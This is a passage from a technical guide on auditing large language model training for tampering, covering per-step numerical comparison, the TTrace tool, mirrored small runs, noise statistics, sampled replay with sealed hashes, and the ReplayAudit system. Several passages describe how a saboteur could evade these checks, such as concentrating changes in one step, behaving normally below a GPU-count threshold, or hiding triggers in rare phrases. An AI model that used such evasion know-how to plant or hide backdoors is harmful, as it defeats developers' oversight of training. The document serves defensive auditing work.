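6. **Compare one optimizer update.** Both optimizers should start from the same gradient and the same saved state. Comparing only the new weights is not enough. Adam, a common optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If a kernel multiplies every gradient by 1.001, both parts eventually grow by the same factor and the update hardly changes. The alteration then does little harm, but it is visible only in the gradient.

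7. **Reload and repeat.** The developer loads another saved state from the original run into both programs and tests another batch. The test should include early and late checkpoints, because a fault may depend on the size of the weights.

#### Why both programs should restart from the same state

If the two programs continue training separately, each step starts from slightly different weights. Suppose their results differ by 0.0001 after one step and the difference grows by 1% per step. After 1,000 steps the difference is about 2.1, which could hide almost any fault. Reloading a shared state before every step keeps the harmless difference near 0.0001. It also shows where a fault lies, because both versions of a layer have the same weights and input.

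*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time comparing a single training step in detail can save. In its example, a bug selected the wrong token embeddings when a model was split across GPUs. The buggy and correct programs, trained separately, ran for more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, before their losses differed by 3%. The TTrace tool found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing one step.

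Starting both programs from the same checkpoint assumes that the checkpoint is correct, so the comparison can't detect tampering in earlier steps. The developer can cover a stretch of training by loading each saved state in turn and checking that it leads to the next one, but only if the original run saved its state at every step.

### Setting a tolerance

The size of a harmless difference depends on the number format. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. To compare whole arrays, Jiang and colleagues use the relative error

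‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's elements. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.1), the relative error is 0.1 / 5, or 2%.

The developer can set the tolerance in three stages.

An auditor can measure rounding error by running each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing both the suspect layer and a trusted BF16 version with the result. If the trusted version has a relative error of 0.3%, an error of 0.32% in the suspect layer would be unremarkable, but 0.9% would need an explanation. The suspect program often cannot run in higher precision itself, because fast kernels such as FlashAttention accept only certain number formats, so the reference implementation has to include the 64-bit calculation.

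The developer should calibrate a tolerance for each layer, because rounding errors build up as numbers pass through the model and layer 80 may need a wider tolerance than layer 2. Gradients need their own tolerances. The developer should use many batches for this and keep some aside to test the final settings. Testing five arrays in each of 100 layers on 100 batches takes 50,000 comparisons, so if one comparison in a thousand raised a false alarm, there would be about 50 false alarms.

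The developer can measure how small a fault the test detects by planting known faults in a copy of the suspect program. The planted fault might multiply a gradient by 1.001, skip one row of an array, or leave out one GPU's contribution to a sum. The developer then makes each fault smaller until the test misses it. If the test misses the factor of 1.001, a clean result does not rule out an alteration of that size.

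#### A small error repeated over many elements

An error that is too small to detect in one number can be obvious across a large array. Suppose the differences between two untampered stacks are random, with a typical size of 0.4%, and the developer accepts a relative error of up to 1%. Suppose also that an altered kernel makes every gradient 0.1% too large.

For an element whose correct value is 0.2, results typically fall between 0.1992 and 0.2008 with the unaltered kernel and between 0.1994 and 0.2010 with the altered one. These ranges overlap almost completely, so checking one element can't reliably show whether the kernel was altered.

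Checking the relative error of the whole array would not catch the constant part either. The random and constant parts combine as √(0.4² + 0.1²), so the error rises only from 0.400% to 0.412%, still far below the tolerance.

The developer can instead look for a common scale factor. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the suspect gradients, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the reference gradients, the best-fitting factor is

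s = Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ bᵢ²

Random differences mostly cancel in this sum, but the extra 0.1% does not. For n independent elements of similar size, the random error in s is about 0.4% divided by √n.

| Elements compared | Random error in s | Size of the 0.1% alteration relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.25 times |
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 25 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 250 times |

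With a million elements, s would be very close to 1.001, and random rounding could not explain the difference from 1. However, some matrix units cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which can shift results in one direction even without tampering. The developer should therefore measure s on a clean pair of programs and look for a change from that baseline.

Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two arrays and ignores their lengths, would miss this alteration. The scale factor would miss an alteration that raises half the gradients and lowers the other half by the same proportion. The developer can look for that kind of alteration by recording the signed difference for every weight and averaging it over many batches. An alteration that acts only on a rare token needs a separate test of that token's row, because the other rows would dilute the effect.

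### TTrace

Jiang and colleagues designed TTrace to find bugs in the code that divides training across GPUs. TTrace's reference is a version of the same model that runs on a single device. That version does not have to split arrays or combine results across GPUs, so it avoids many possible mistakes.

1. TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the inputs about as large as a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much harmless rounding each layer produces, and TTrace bases its tolerances on that.
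2. The user writes short notes that describe how the GPUs divide each array. Connecting TTrace to the training program takes fewer than ten lines of code.
3. Both programs run one training step with the same weights and data. When TTrace needs a random test array, it computes the random seed from the array's name, so both programs generate the same values.
4. TTrace puts the pieces from the different GPUs back together and checks for gaps and overlaps. It also reports copies that should be identical but differ, which may mean that an all-reduce is missing.
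5. It compares the complete arrays with the reference and reports any difference above the tolerance.
6. To locate the fault, it overwrites the input to every part of the model with the same values in both programs. An error in one part then cannot spread to the next.

The tolerances depend on the assumption that no layer greatly enlarges a small change in its input. Under this assumption, the expected difference after L layers grows roughly in proportion to L × ε, where ε is the relative rounding error of the number format. For the gradient of layer l, the limit grows in proportion to C^(L + 1 − l) × ε, where C describes how much each layer can enlarge an error in the backward pass. Over 100 layers, C = 1.01 multiplies an error by about 2.7, but C = 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Jiang and colleagues prove that newly initialized transformer layers are likely to satisfy the assumption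 in the forward pass, and they assume that the backward pass is stable. A developer who tests a later checkpoint should therefore measure the tolerances again.

In tests on eight NVIDIA L40S GPUs, TTrace found all 11 known bugs that Jiang and colleagues had collected from Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, and three new ones. NVIDIA confirmed all three new bugs and had fixed two by the time the paper appeared. Eight of the 14 bugs involved wrong computation, four wrong communication between GPUs, and two missing communication.

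The bugs caused errors that were large compared with rounding error. In the two cases that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the errors were about 100 times ε, or tens of per cent in BF16. The altered kernel's error of 0.1% is several hundred times smaller and below ε.

#### Why TTrace missed nine of ByteDance's faults

TTrace detected 11 of ByteDance's 20 production failures. Only four of the 20 cases could run on a single GPU. For the other 16, Zhou and colleagues used their own deterministic replay to supply a reference that ran on several GPUs, which made the test fairly favorable to TTrace.

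TTrace missed very small errors, kernels that gave varying results, and occasional timing errors. It treats any difference smaller than its measured rounding error as harmless. In two cases, a fault damaged only a few numbers in a gradient, and later sums diluted the damage until it was far below the tolerance. Saving so many arrays also changed the program's timing, which made some timing errors harder to reproduce.

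A saboteur would probably prefer a small or occasional change, so these results matter more for detecting tampering than TTrace's success at catching larger bugs. The single-device reference is also a weak defence against altered kernels, because it normally uses the same libraries and the same type of chip as the full run.

For models too large for one device, Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping part of the model in the host computer's memory, or letting the reference divide the work only by methods that developers have already checked. Either option adds code that could itself contain a fault.

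### Moving a model between kinds of chip

Developers also have commercial reasons to run one model on several kinds of chip. A company that already does so has much of what it needs to build an independent reference implementation.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained a 290-billion-parameter model on nine trillion tokens using five hardware configurations. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ant Group's Ling Team, 2025) estimates that cheaper chips reduced the cost of training on a trillion tokens from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan. The chips' peak speeds ranged from 120 to 989 trillion operations per second, and only two of the five types supported 8-bit floating-point numbers.

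Some operations for mixture-of-experts models were missing on certain platforms or behaved differently. Even after the software ensured accurate basic operations, small precision errors could accumulate over a long run and cause significantly different outcomes on different hardware. A developer who compares only the final models from two kinds of chip therefore can't treat every difference as suspicious. Ant Group aimed to train a good model at lower cost, so its experience does not show how small an alteration such a comparison could detect.

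#### Anthropic's faults on different platforms

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to InfoQ, it has a policy of "strict equivalence standards for model implementations" across the three platforms. Even so, three faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. They affected deployed models, not models in training, but they show how faults can depend on the platform.

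Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to servers configured for longer texts. At its worst, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but at most 0.18% of those through Amazon's Bedrock service. Comparing two chips numerically would not have found this fault, because the arithmetic was correct.

Another fault came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

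The remaining fault involved the XLA compiler bug mentioned earlier. The model computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.3011 and 0.3014 tie in BF16, because both round to about 0.3008, but a 32-bit operation ranks the second token higher. Such mismatches between operations sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

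Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Removing it in August 2025 exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. A layer-by-layer comparison could miss a fault like this, because saving intermediate results may change how the compiler builds the program. The developer should also compare the final outputs of the unmodified production program, using the real batch sizes.

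Anthropic's ordinary evaluations did not reveal the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Comparing numerical results across different hardware was more informative. Anthropic reduced the compiler bug to a short test program, which returned correct results on a CPU.

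## Mirrored small runs and the smallest difference they can show

The single-step comparisons in the previous section can miss an alteration that has little effect in any one step but adds up over thousands. A mirrored small run can reveal such an effect by training a small model from start to finish on both the suspect stack and a trusted one. However, even two honest runs produce slightly different models, so the developer can usually detect an alteration only if its effect is larger than that normal variation.

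### Setting up the comparison

1. **Shrink the model or the schedule.** The developer might cut a 70-billion-parameter model to one billion parameters and train it on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion.
2. **Keep the recipe.** The data mixture, tokenizer, optimizer, number formats and shape of the learning-rate schedule stay the same as in the real run. The best learning rate often changes with the size of the model, so the developer may have to adjust it, but both stacks must use the same value.
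3. **Give both stacks the same start.** One seed can produce different starting weights on different chips. The developer therefore generates the weights and the data order once and loads them into both stacks.
4. **Train several times on each stack.** Each repeat uses a new seed, which shows how much honest runs vary.
5. **Score every model with one trusted program.** The program measures the loss on held-out text, which none of the models trained on, and then runs some standard tasks. If the suspect stack scored its own models, an alteration could falsify the scores too.
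6. **Compare the averages with a limit fixed in advance.** A developer who sets the limit after seeing the results can too easily explain away an awkward one.

Developers run similar tests before they upgrade a framework. They train a small model on the old and new versions and check for regressions, where something has become worse. *Making Pytorch Training Regressions visible in Practice*, a 2026 conference talk, warns that training curves can stay close while the loss on validation data shifts noticeably.

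A model can have a plausible loss and still contain a bug. *Prove It's Right*, a guide from the chip maker Tenstorrent, describes a model with a bug in its position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text. The uncertainty of the model's predictions was 4.75 nats, far below the 10.37 nats of random guessing, so it had clearly learned a lot. The developers found the bug only when they compared the model's held-out loss with the value recorded during training.

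### MLPerf's convergence check

The public benchmark MLPerf Training uses a formal version of this comparison. It measures how quickly different computers can train a given model to a given quality. Entrants may rewrite the training program for their own chips, but in the main division they must keep the reference's data preparation, model, training method and quality target, as Dell explains in a white paper on its own entry. The organizers need to know that a fast result comes from a fast computer rather than an easier version of the task.

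MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, sets the number of runs each entrant must submit, usually 10. The reference program's developers train the model at least twice that many times with different seeds, at each of at least three batch sizes. They record how many training examples each run needs to reach the target loss. A checking program rejects any entry that needs significantly fewer examples than the reference runs.

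One of the benchmarks trains Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from random weights to a loss of 3.3. MLCommons lets entrants change only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises. A participant, psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted the checking program's output for one entry:

- The 20 reference runs needed between 196,608 and 233,472 examples, with a mean of 215,040 and a standard deviation of 11,977.
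- The lowest average that the check would accept was 206,333.
- The entry averaged 180,576, which is 16% below the reference mean, and failed.

The limit matches a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf discards an entrant's best and worst results before averaging. If the test does this to both groups, 18 reference runs and 8 submitted runs remain, and the limit is

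215,040 − 1.7109 × 11,977 × √(1/18 + 1/8) = 206,333

The factor of 1.7109 gives an honest entry a 5% chance of failing.

The participant who reported the failure treated it as a mismatch in settings. The proposed remedies were to lengthen the warm-up and adjust the learning rate, or to collect new reference runs. Untampered software can also produce different results. Mattson (2020), in a talk about the benchmark's early rounds, lists differences between frameworks' optimizers that affected how fast models learned. A developer who sees a clear difference between two stacks should therefore first check that both follow the same recipe, including the optimizer's formula.

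MLPerf's check would be a poor tampering test as it stands, because it flags only models that learn faster than the reference. An entry that learns more slowly passes. A saboteur is at least as likely to make a model worse, so the developer needs a test that detects both faster and slower learning.

### Exact runs and noisy runs

How much a mirrored run can reveal depends mainly on whether the two stacks can produce the same bits.

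If the two stacks can produce bitwise-identical results, one run on each with the same seed is enough. Suppose the developer suspects a downloaded library and has built the same version from source. With the deterministic settings described earlier, the two small runs should match exactly. The altered kernel from the earlier examples would cause a mismatch at the first step if the small model uses it. But harmless changes, such as a new order of addition in an updated library, also cause a mismatch.

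If the stacks round differently, as they usually do when the trusted stack uses a different framework or another manufacturer's chips, the developer has to compare the finished models. The developer can then detect an alteration only if it changes the loss or the task scores by more than chance does.

### How far honest runs drift apart

Using the same seed on both stacks does not remove the noise. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, researchers repeated a training run of a one-billion-parameter model with identical starting weights, data order, code and settings, but left deterministic mode off.

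- After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays already differed, by two or three parts in a million overall.
- The printed loss, which had four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. In a later stage of training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the losses of two identical runs separated from step 3.
- After 100 steps the weights differed by about 2%, whether the runs used the same machine or two machines of the same type.
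- After all 69,369 steps, two reruns from the same seed were about 94% as far apart as two runs with different seeds.

The finished reruns were about equally good, with held-out losses of 2.6489 and 2.6522 and average scores of 58.1% and 57.8% on ten benchmarks. The researchers then gave both models the same safety training and tried about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. The success rates of individual prompts had a correlation of 0.85 between the two reruns, compared with 0.985 between two models built on the same run. It is therefore normal for the suspect stack's model to refuse different prompts from the trusted one, even without tampering.

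To measure the noise between seeds, the same researchers scored 75 models that Ai2 had released, three for each of 25 datasets. The standard deviation was 0.0125 for the held-out loss and 0.58 percentage points for the average benchmark score.

Other measurements vary with the model and the recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. With five runs each, these figures are too imprecise to rank. Still, either kind of randomness alone produced most of the noise, so fixing just one reduces the noise only slightly.

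*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports the lowest figures. Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens, repeating each one many times. The standard deviation ranged from 0.0002 with a batch size of 32 to 0.0032 with a batch size of 256. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only three runs, and the true values could plausibly be six times as large.

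Task scores are usually noisier than the loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly from seed to seed, even with a fixed data order, while the loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of questions gave a 1,000-question benchmark a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, and retraining with another seed moved the score about twice that much. The developer should therefore use the held-out loss as the main measure and task scores to look for large effects on particular skills.

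### The smallest detectable difference

Suppose the developer trains n models on each stack and the final loss of honest runs has a standard deviation of σ. Chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a typical size of σ × √(2/n). The smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the false-alarm rate to 5% across both directions, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

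With σ = 0.0125 and three runs on each stack, the smallest difference the runs can reliably show is 2.8 × 0.0125 × √(2/3) = 0.0286. If the trusted models have an average loss of 2.655, the developer could count on noticing a difference only if the suspect stack's models averaged about 2.684 or more. A loss 0.0286 higher means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability about 3% lower on average. The developer would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an alteration that raised the loss by 0.01.

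| Measured noise | σ | Three runs on each stack | Ten runs on each stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-billion-parameter models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | 0.0125 | 0.0286 | 0.0157 |
| 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 0.0082 | 0.0188 | 0.0103 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 256, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 0.0032 | 0.0073 | 0.0040 |

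The formula assumes that the developer already knows σ well, for example from dozens of earlier runs. If the only estimate comes from the three runs on each stack, the factor rises from 2.8 to about 3.8.

Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many runs. With σ = 0.0125, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 25 runs on each stack, and detecting 0.001 takes 2,450. Detecting a final difference of 0.00001, the size of the first shift from ByteDance's faulty embedding kernel, would take about 24.5 million. If a backdoor leaves the average loss unchanged, this comparison would not detect it with any number of runs.

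The researchers who repeated Ai2's run used a similar test to check that their own hardware and software had trained the model properly. They compared each new loss x with the average m of Ai2's three runs by computing

z = |x − m| / (σ × √(4/3))

and accepted anything up to 2. The 4/3 allows for the noise in the one new run and in the average of the three old ones. With m = 2.6551 and x = 2.6489, z was 0.43, so the rerun passed easily. But any loss between about 2.626 and 2.684 would have passed too. The check could rule out a badly broken stack but not a slightly altered one.

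### Reducing the noise

Lower noise saves many runs, because the number needed depends on the square of σ. MLCommons (2026) describes how a task force from AMD, NVIDIA and NIT University prepared a benchmark based on a 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. At first, the number of examples needed to reach the target loss had a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. Three changes brought this below 5%:

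- The evaluation program had been shuffling the validation data before every test. It now uses the same 1,024 examples each time.
- The task force raised Adam's epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Epsilon is a small constant in the optimizer's division that prevents very large updates when the gradients are tiny.
- Every entrant now draws the starting weights from a distribution with the same spread.

With 10 runs on each stack, the smallest detectable difference falls from about 19% to about 6%. A developer looking for tampering can copy the fixed validation set without any drawback. Changing epsilon is riskier, because the small run may then not reproduce an effect that depends on the original setting.

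Averaging each run's scores over its last few checkpoints also helps, because a lucky or unlucky final checkpoint then counts for less. *Signal and Noise* (2025) does this before measuring the noise between seeds.

The developer can also match the seeds, using each seed to train one model on each stack and averaging the differences within the pairs. If those differences have standard deviation s across n pairs, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × s / √n, which can be much smaller than without matching. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. A change in the training method raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the scores. With three matched seeds, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere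 Optimization?* (2026) could rule out that a change to the optimizer improved the loss by more than 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, or 0.0025 at 3.1 billion.

Matching the runs may help less when the two stacks round differently. The two same-seed reruns described earlier had final weights almost as far apart as those of unrelated runs. Their losses differed by only 0.0033, but two unrelated runs would come that close about 15% of the time, so one pair is not enough to tell whether matching still helps. The developer can test this by training several same-seed pairs on the trusted stack alone, with ordinary nondeterministic settings, and measuring how much the losses differ within each pair.

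The developer should count the runs that fail outright on each stack and compare those counts separately. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, two of five launches of one small model stalled early and ended with a loss 0.14 to 0.20 higher than the rest. The standard deviation was 0.002 without the stalled runs and 0.085 with them. Leaving them out makes the test far more sensitive to small shifts, but it also hides an alteration that only makes stalls more common.

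### What shrinking hides

The statistics apply only to the small model, and an alteration that matters in the real run may have no effect there.

Which kernel runs can depend on a layer's shape, so a layer 1,024 numbers wide may use a different kernel from one 8,192 wide. If someone altered only the wide layer's kernel, the small run would never execute the altered code.

**Collectives used only at scale.** A small run on one eight-GPU machine sends no gradients between machines, so it doesn't test the code that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs or the network drivers and switches that carry them.

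A small run can miss an alteration that acts only on a rare pattern of tokens. Suppose the alteration acts on a phrase that appears about once in 10 billion tokens. The phrase would appear about 100 times in a real run on a trillion tokens, but a small run on 2 billion tokens has only an 18% chance of including it at all. Accidental faults can also depend on rare patterns, as the race condition in ByteDance's embedding kernel did.

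**Late effects.** Weights and gradients late in a long run differ from those at the start, and a small error may take many steps to build up. The conference talk on PyTorch regressions describes runs that look normal at first and fail only once a bug has compounded. MLPerf's Llama 3.1 8B benchmark would miss such a fault because, as AMD points out, it covers only an early part of training.

Small runs can miss a difference that appears only in larger models. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* compares a new method of training language models with one-bit weights to an existing one. On one dataset, the two methods' losses were within 0.15% of each other at 0.5 million and 3.3 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings, but at 19 million the new method's loss was 10.2% higher. The cause was an instability early in training, and limiting the size of each update reduced the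 gap to 1%.

An attacker can also hide tampering from small runs by altering a library so that it checks how many GPUs are in use, or how wide a layer is, and behaves normally below some threshold.

### Keeping the production shapes

The developer can recover much of the lost coverage by shrinking only the number of layers. A typical transformer layer of width d has about 12 × d² weights, or about 805 million at a width of 8,192. Eighty such layers have 64 billion weights, but two have only 1.6 billion, few enough to train on one eight-GPU machine. The text length, the micro-batch size and the number of GPUs that share each layer should also match the real run, because they determine the size of the matrices on each GPU.

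The developer can see how well this works by profiling a few steps of the real run and the small one and comparing the kernels they use. Any kernel that appears only in the real run needs its own test.

The developer can also run the full model on all its GPUs for perhaps 20 steps. This uses the production kernels and collectives, and the trusted stack can repeat the same steps more slowly on fewer chips. Twenty steps are too few for a small alteration to show in the loss, so the developer should compare gradients and weight updates using the methods of the previous section.

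Collectives are simple enough to test on the full cluster with whole numbers. If GPU 0 contributes 0, GPU 1 contributes 1, and so on up to GPU 1,023, the total must be exactly 523,776 in 32-bit arithmetic, regardless of the order of addition. If the collective left out GPU 5 and counted GPU 6 twice, the total would be 523,777. An altered collective could detect such regular inputs, so the developer should also try random whole numbers in arrays as large as the real gradients.

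The developer can build special batches to cover rare tokens. A batch of 4 million tokens can include every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary about 31 times. Covering every combination of tokens is much harder, because the same vocabulary has more than 16 billion possible pairs and a trigger may be several tokens long.

Effects that appear late in training are the hardest to reproduce at small scale. The developer can run the small model's whole schedule, including the final learning-rate decay, or start both stacks from a late checkpoint of the small model. Neither test gives the small model the weights that the large model has after months of training, so both can miss an alteration that depends on those weights. To look for one, the developer has to replay steps of the real run from that run's late checkpoints.

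## How many steps to replay and what the checks cost

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that replaying a large training run in full costs as much as the original run. Hatta considers full reproduction of a trillion-parameter model unrealistic for most organizations at 2026 prices, and suggests that outsiders rebuild only sampled parts of the training. A developer must also choose between replaying the whole run and replaying a sample. The number of steps to replay depends on how many steps the tampering altered, and the cost of each replay depends largely on how often the run saved its state.

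### The sampling rule

Suppose the tampering altered a fraction f of the steps, and the developer replays k steps chosen at random. Each replay has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an unaltered step, so the chance of missing every altered step is about

(1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered step, the chance of missing them all, (1 − f)^k, must be 0.05 or less. So k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3 / f when f is small.

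If an altered library changes every step, replaying one step is enough to detect it, provided the reference is clean. The kernel that multiplies a gradient by 1.001 changes every step after the developer installs it. If the developer installs it halfway through the run, f is 0.5 and five replays are enough, since the chance that all five miss the altered steps is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

If the tampering altered 1% of the steps, the developer needs to replay 299 randomly chosen steps for a 95% chance of including an altered one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That is 0.3% of a run with 100,000 steps. For short runs the formula overstates the number, because the developer never draws the same step twice. In a run of 1,000 steps, 258 replays are enough.

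If the tampering altered a single step, replaying k of the run's N steps finds it with probability k / N. The developer then has to replay 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well replay all of it.

A rare trigger falls between these cases. The phrase from the previous section, which appears about 100 times in a trillion tokens, would affect about 100 of 250,000 steps if each step handled 4 million tokens. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, a checker must replay about 7,500 steps, or 3% of the run.

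The rule assumes that replaying an altered step always reveals the alteration. If a loose tolerance lets half of the alterations go undetected, the chance that a replay finds one falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of replays needed doubles to 598.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on small networks of up to 500,000 parameters. The trainer skipped part of the training and submitted invented records for it, and the checker replayed ten random segments of 50 steps each. With 10% of the run invented, the rule predicts that at most 35% of the cheats escape detection, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the network. Nearly all the excess in the 49% case was due to chance in which segments were picked. With 30% invented, 2% to 4% escaped, against a predicted 3%. One cheat escaped because the trainer had honestly computed 35 of a segment's 50 steps, which brought the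 error within the tolerance.

Attackers can use the rule too. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that an attacker's best strategy against random checks is to concentrate the changes in as few places as possible. One step can be enough, because whoever controls it can write any weights they like. Training then continues correctly from the altered weights, so replaying later steps won't reveal the tampering.

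### Sealing the record before drawing the sample

Random sampling works only if nobody can predict the sample or change the record after it is drawn. An insider who knew the developer would replay steps 4,210 and 71,633 could leave those two alone and alter others. An insider who could edit the files after the sample was drawn could rerun the chosen steps without tampering and replace the stored results.

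The developer therefore commits to the record before drawing the numbers of the steps to replay. During the run, a separate machine receives a cryptographic hash of each saved state. At the end, it combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. Changing any saved state would change that final value, so a matching value shows that the record has not changed since. The developer still needs the replays to check whether the record was accurate to begin with.

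Drawing segments to check during the run can expose a problem before the developer runs thousands more steps. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the developer draws a fixed number of segments and reveals them as training proceeds, a cheat knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws reveal nothing about future ones. Jin and colleagues prefer to wait until training ends, because even the timing of the checks can reveal how often they happen. For a developer checking its own run, independent draws during training seem the better choice, since early detection saves compute.

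The developer should also confirm that the state at the end of each segment has the same hash as the state at the start of the next, and that the final state matches the released model. These checks take almost no compute and cover every boundary between segments. Nguyen and colleagues note that without them, a trainer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another.

### What checkpoint spacing does to the price

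Every replay has to start from a saved checkpoint. If checkpoints are saved every g steps, checking a randomly chosen step therefore requires replaying (g + 1) / 2 steps on average.

The table applies this to an illustrative 70-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps. At an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, which covers the weight and two optimizer values, each checkpoint takes 840 gigabytes.

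| Steps between checkpoints | Average replay for one drawn step | Steps replayed for 299 draws | Storage for all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 84,000 TB |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3,140 | 4,200 TB |
| 100 | 50.5 | 15,100 | 840 TB |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 149,650 | 84 TB |

In the last row, separate replays would take more steps than the whole run. Draws from the same interval can share a replay, which reduces the total to about 68,000 steps.

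The developer can also compare the extra steps, which helps if the altered steps are scattered. If the altered 1% is scattered at random, a stretch of 100 steps contains at least one altered step 63% of the time, and replaying three full stretches gives a 95% chance of finding one. If the same 1,000 altered steps are consecutive, they fill only about ten of the 1,000 stretches, and the developer again has to replay hundreds of stretches for the same chance. An attacker who knows the rule would make the altered steps consecutive.

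Jin and colleagues make each replay smaller by also saving the values that pass between groups of layers. A checker can then repeat, for example, four layers for eight steps without running the rest of the model. Recording lengthened fine-tuning by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it also took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples, so storage needs would grow quickly over a full pre-training run.

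### ReplayAudit

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) combines sealing, sampling and exact replay in one system. It is designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check whether that company skipped updates, changed the learning rate or invented records. The system covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

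1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting model, the data and the settings.
2. At every step, the trainer records hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after, along with the loss, the size of the weight update and the learning rate. Each record includes a hash of the one before. The trainer also saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. When training ends, the trainer seals the records.
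4. The auditor draws the steps to check.
5. The auditor loads the checkpoint before each drawn step, repeats the computation, and compares every bit of the state and every reported number.

#### Which steps it selects

The auditor scores each step by how unusual its records look. Suppose the loss typically changes by 0.02 between steps, with a spread of 0.01, and the weight update typically has size 0.080, with a spread of 0.005. If a step has a loss change of 0.05 and an update of size 0.090, the loss change is three spreads from its typical value and the update is two spreads from its own, so the step scores 3 + 2 = 5.

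The auditor takes 80% of the draws from the 15% of steps with the highest scores and picks the rest at random from the remaining steps. The random draws are necessary because the trainer writes the numbers that determine the scores. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used a similar way of prioritizing steps earlier, checking the largest weight updates first.

#### The 7B test

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After sealing the records, the auditor drew steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74.

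The auditor accepted the first seven steps it checked and rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. It stopped there and never reached step 51. In separate tests, it rejected steps 19 and 51 and accepted an honest step.

The auditor replayed 34 steps to check those eight. For step 6, it replayed one step from the checkpoint at step 5. It also had to replay steps 1 to 5 to confirm the previous loss, although it had already replayed them when checking step 5. Checking up to the first rejection took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took. In a test on a smaller model, the auditor replayed 395 steps to check every step of a 100-step run, whereas one continuous replay would have needed 100. A developer building a similar tool should merge overlapping replays.

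#### When the scores help

Xia and colleagues then measured whether the scores save time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each kind of tampering, they calculated how many draws would give a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, then timed audits of that size on an untampered run.

| Planted change | Altered steps in the high-scoring group | Draws, purely random | Draws, using scores | Median time, purely random | Median time, using scores |
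|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four in five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s |
| Learning rate multiplied by four in ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s |

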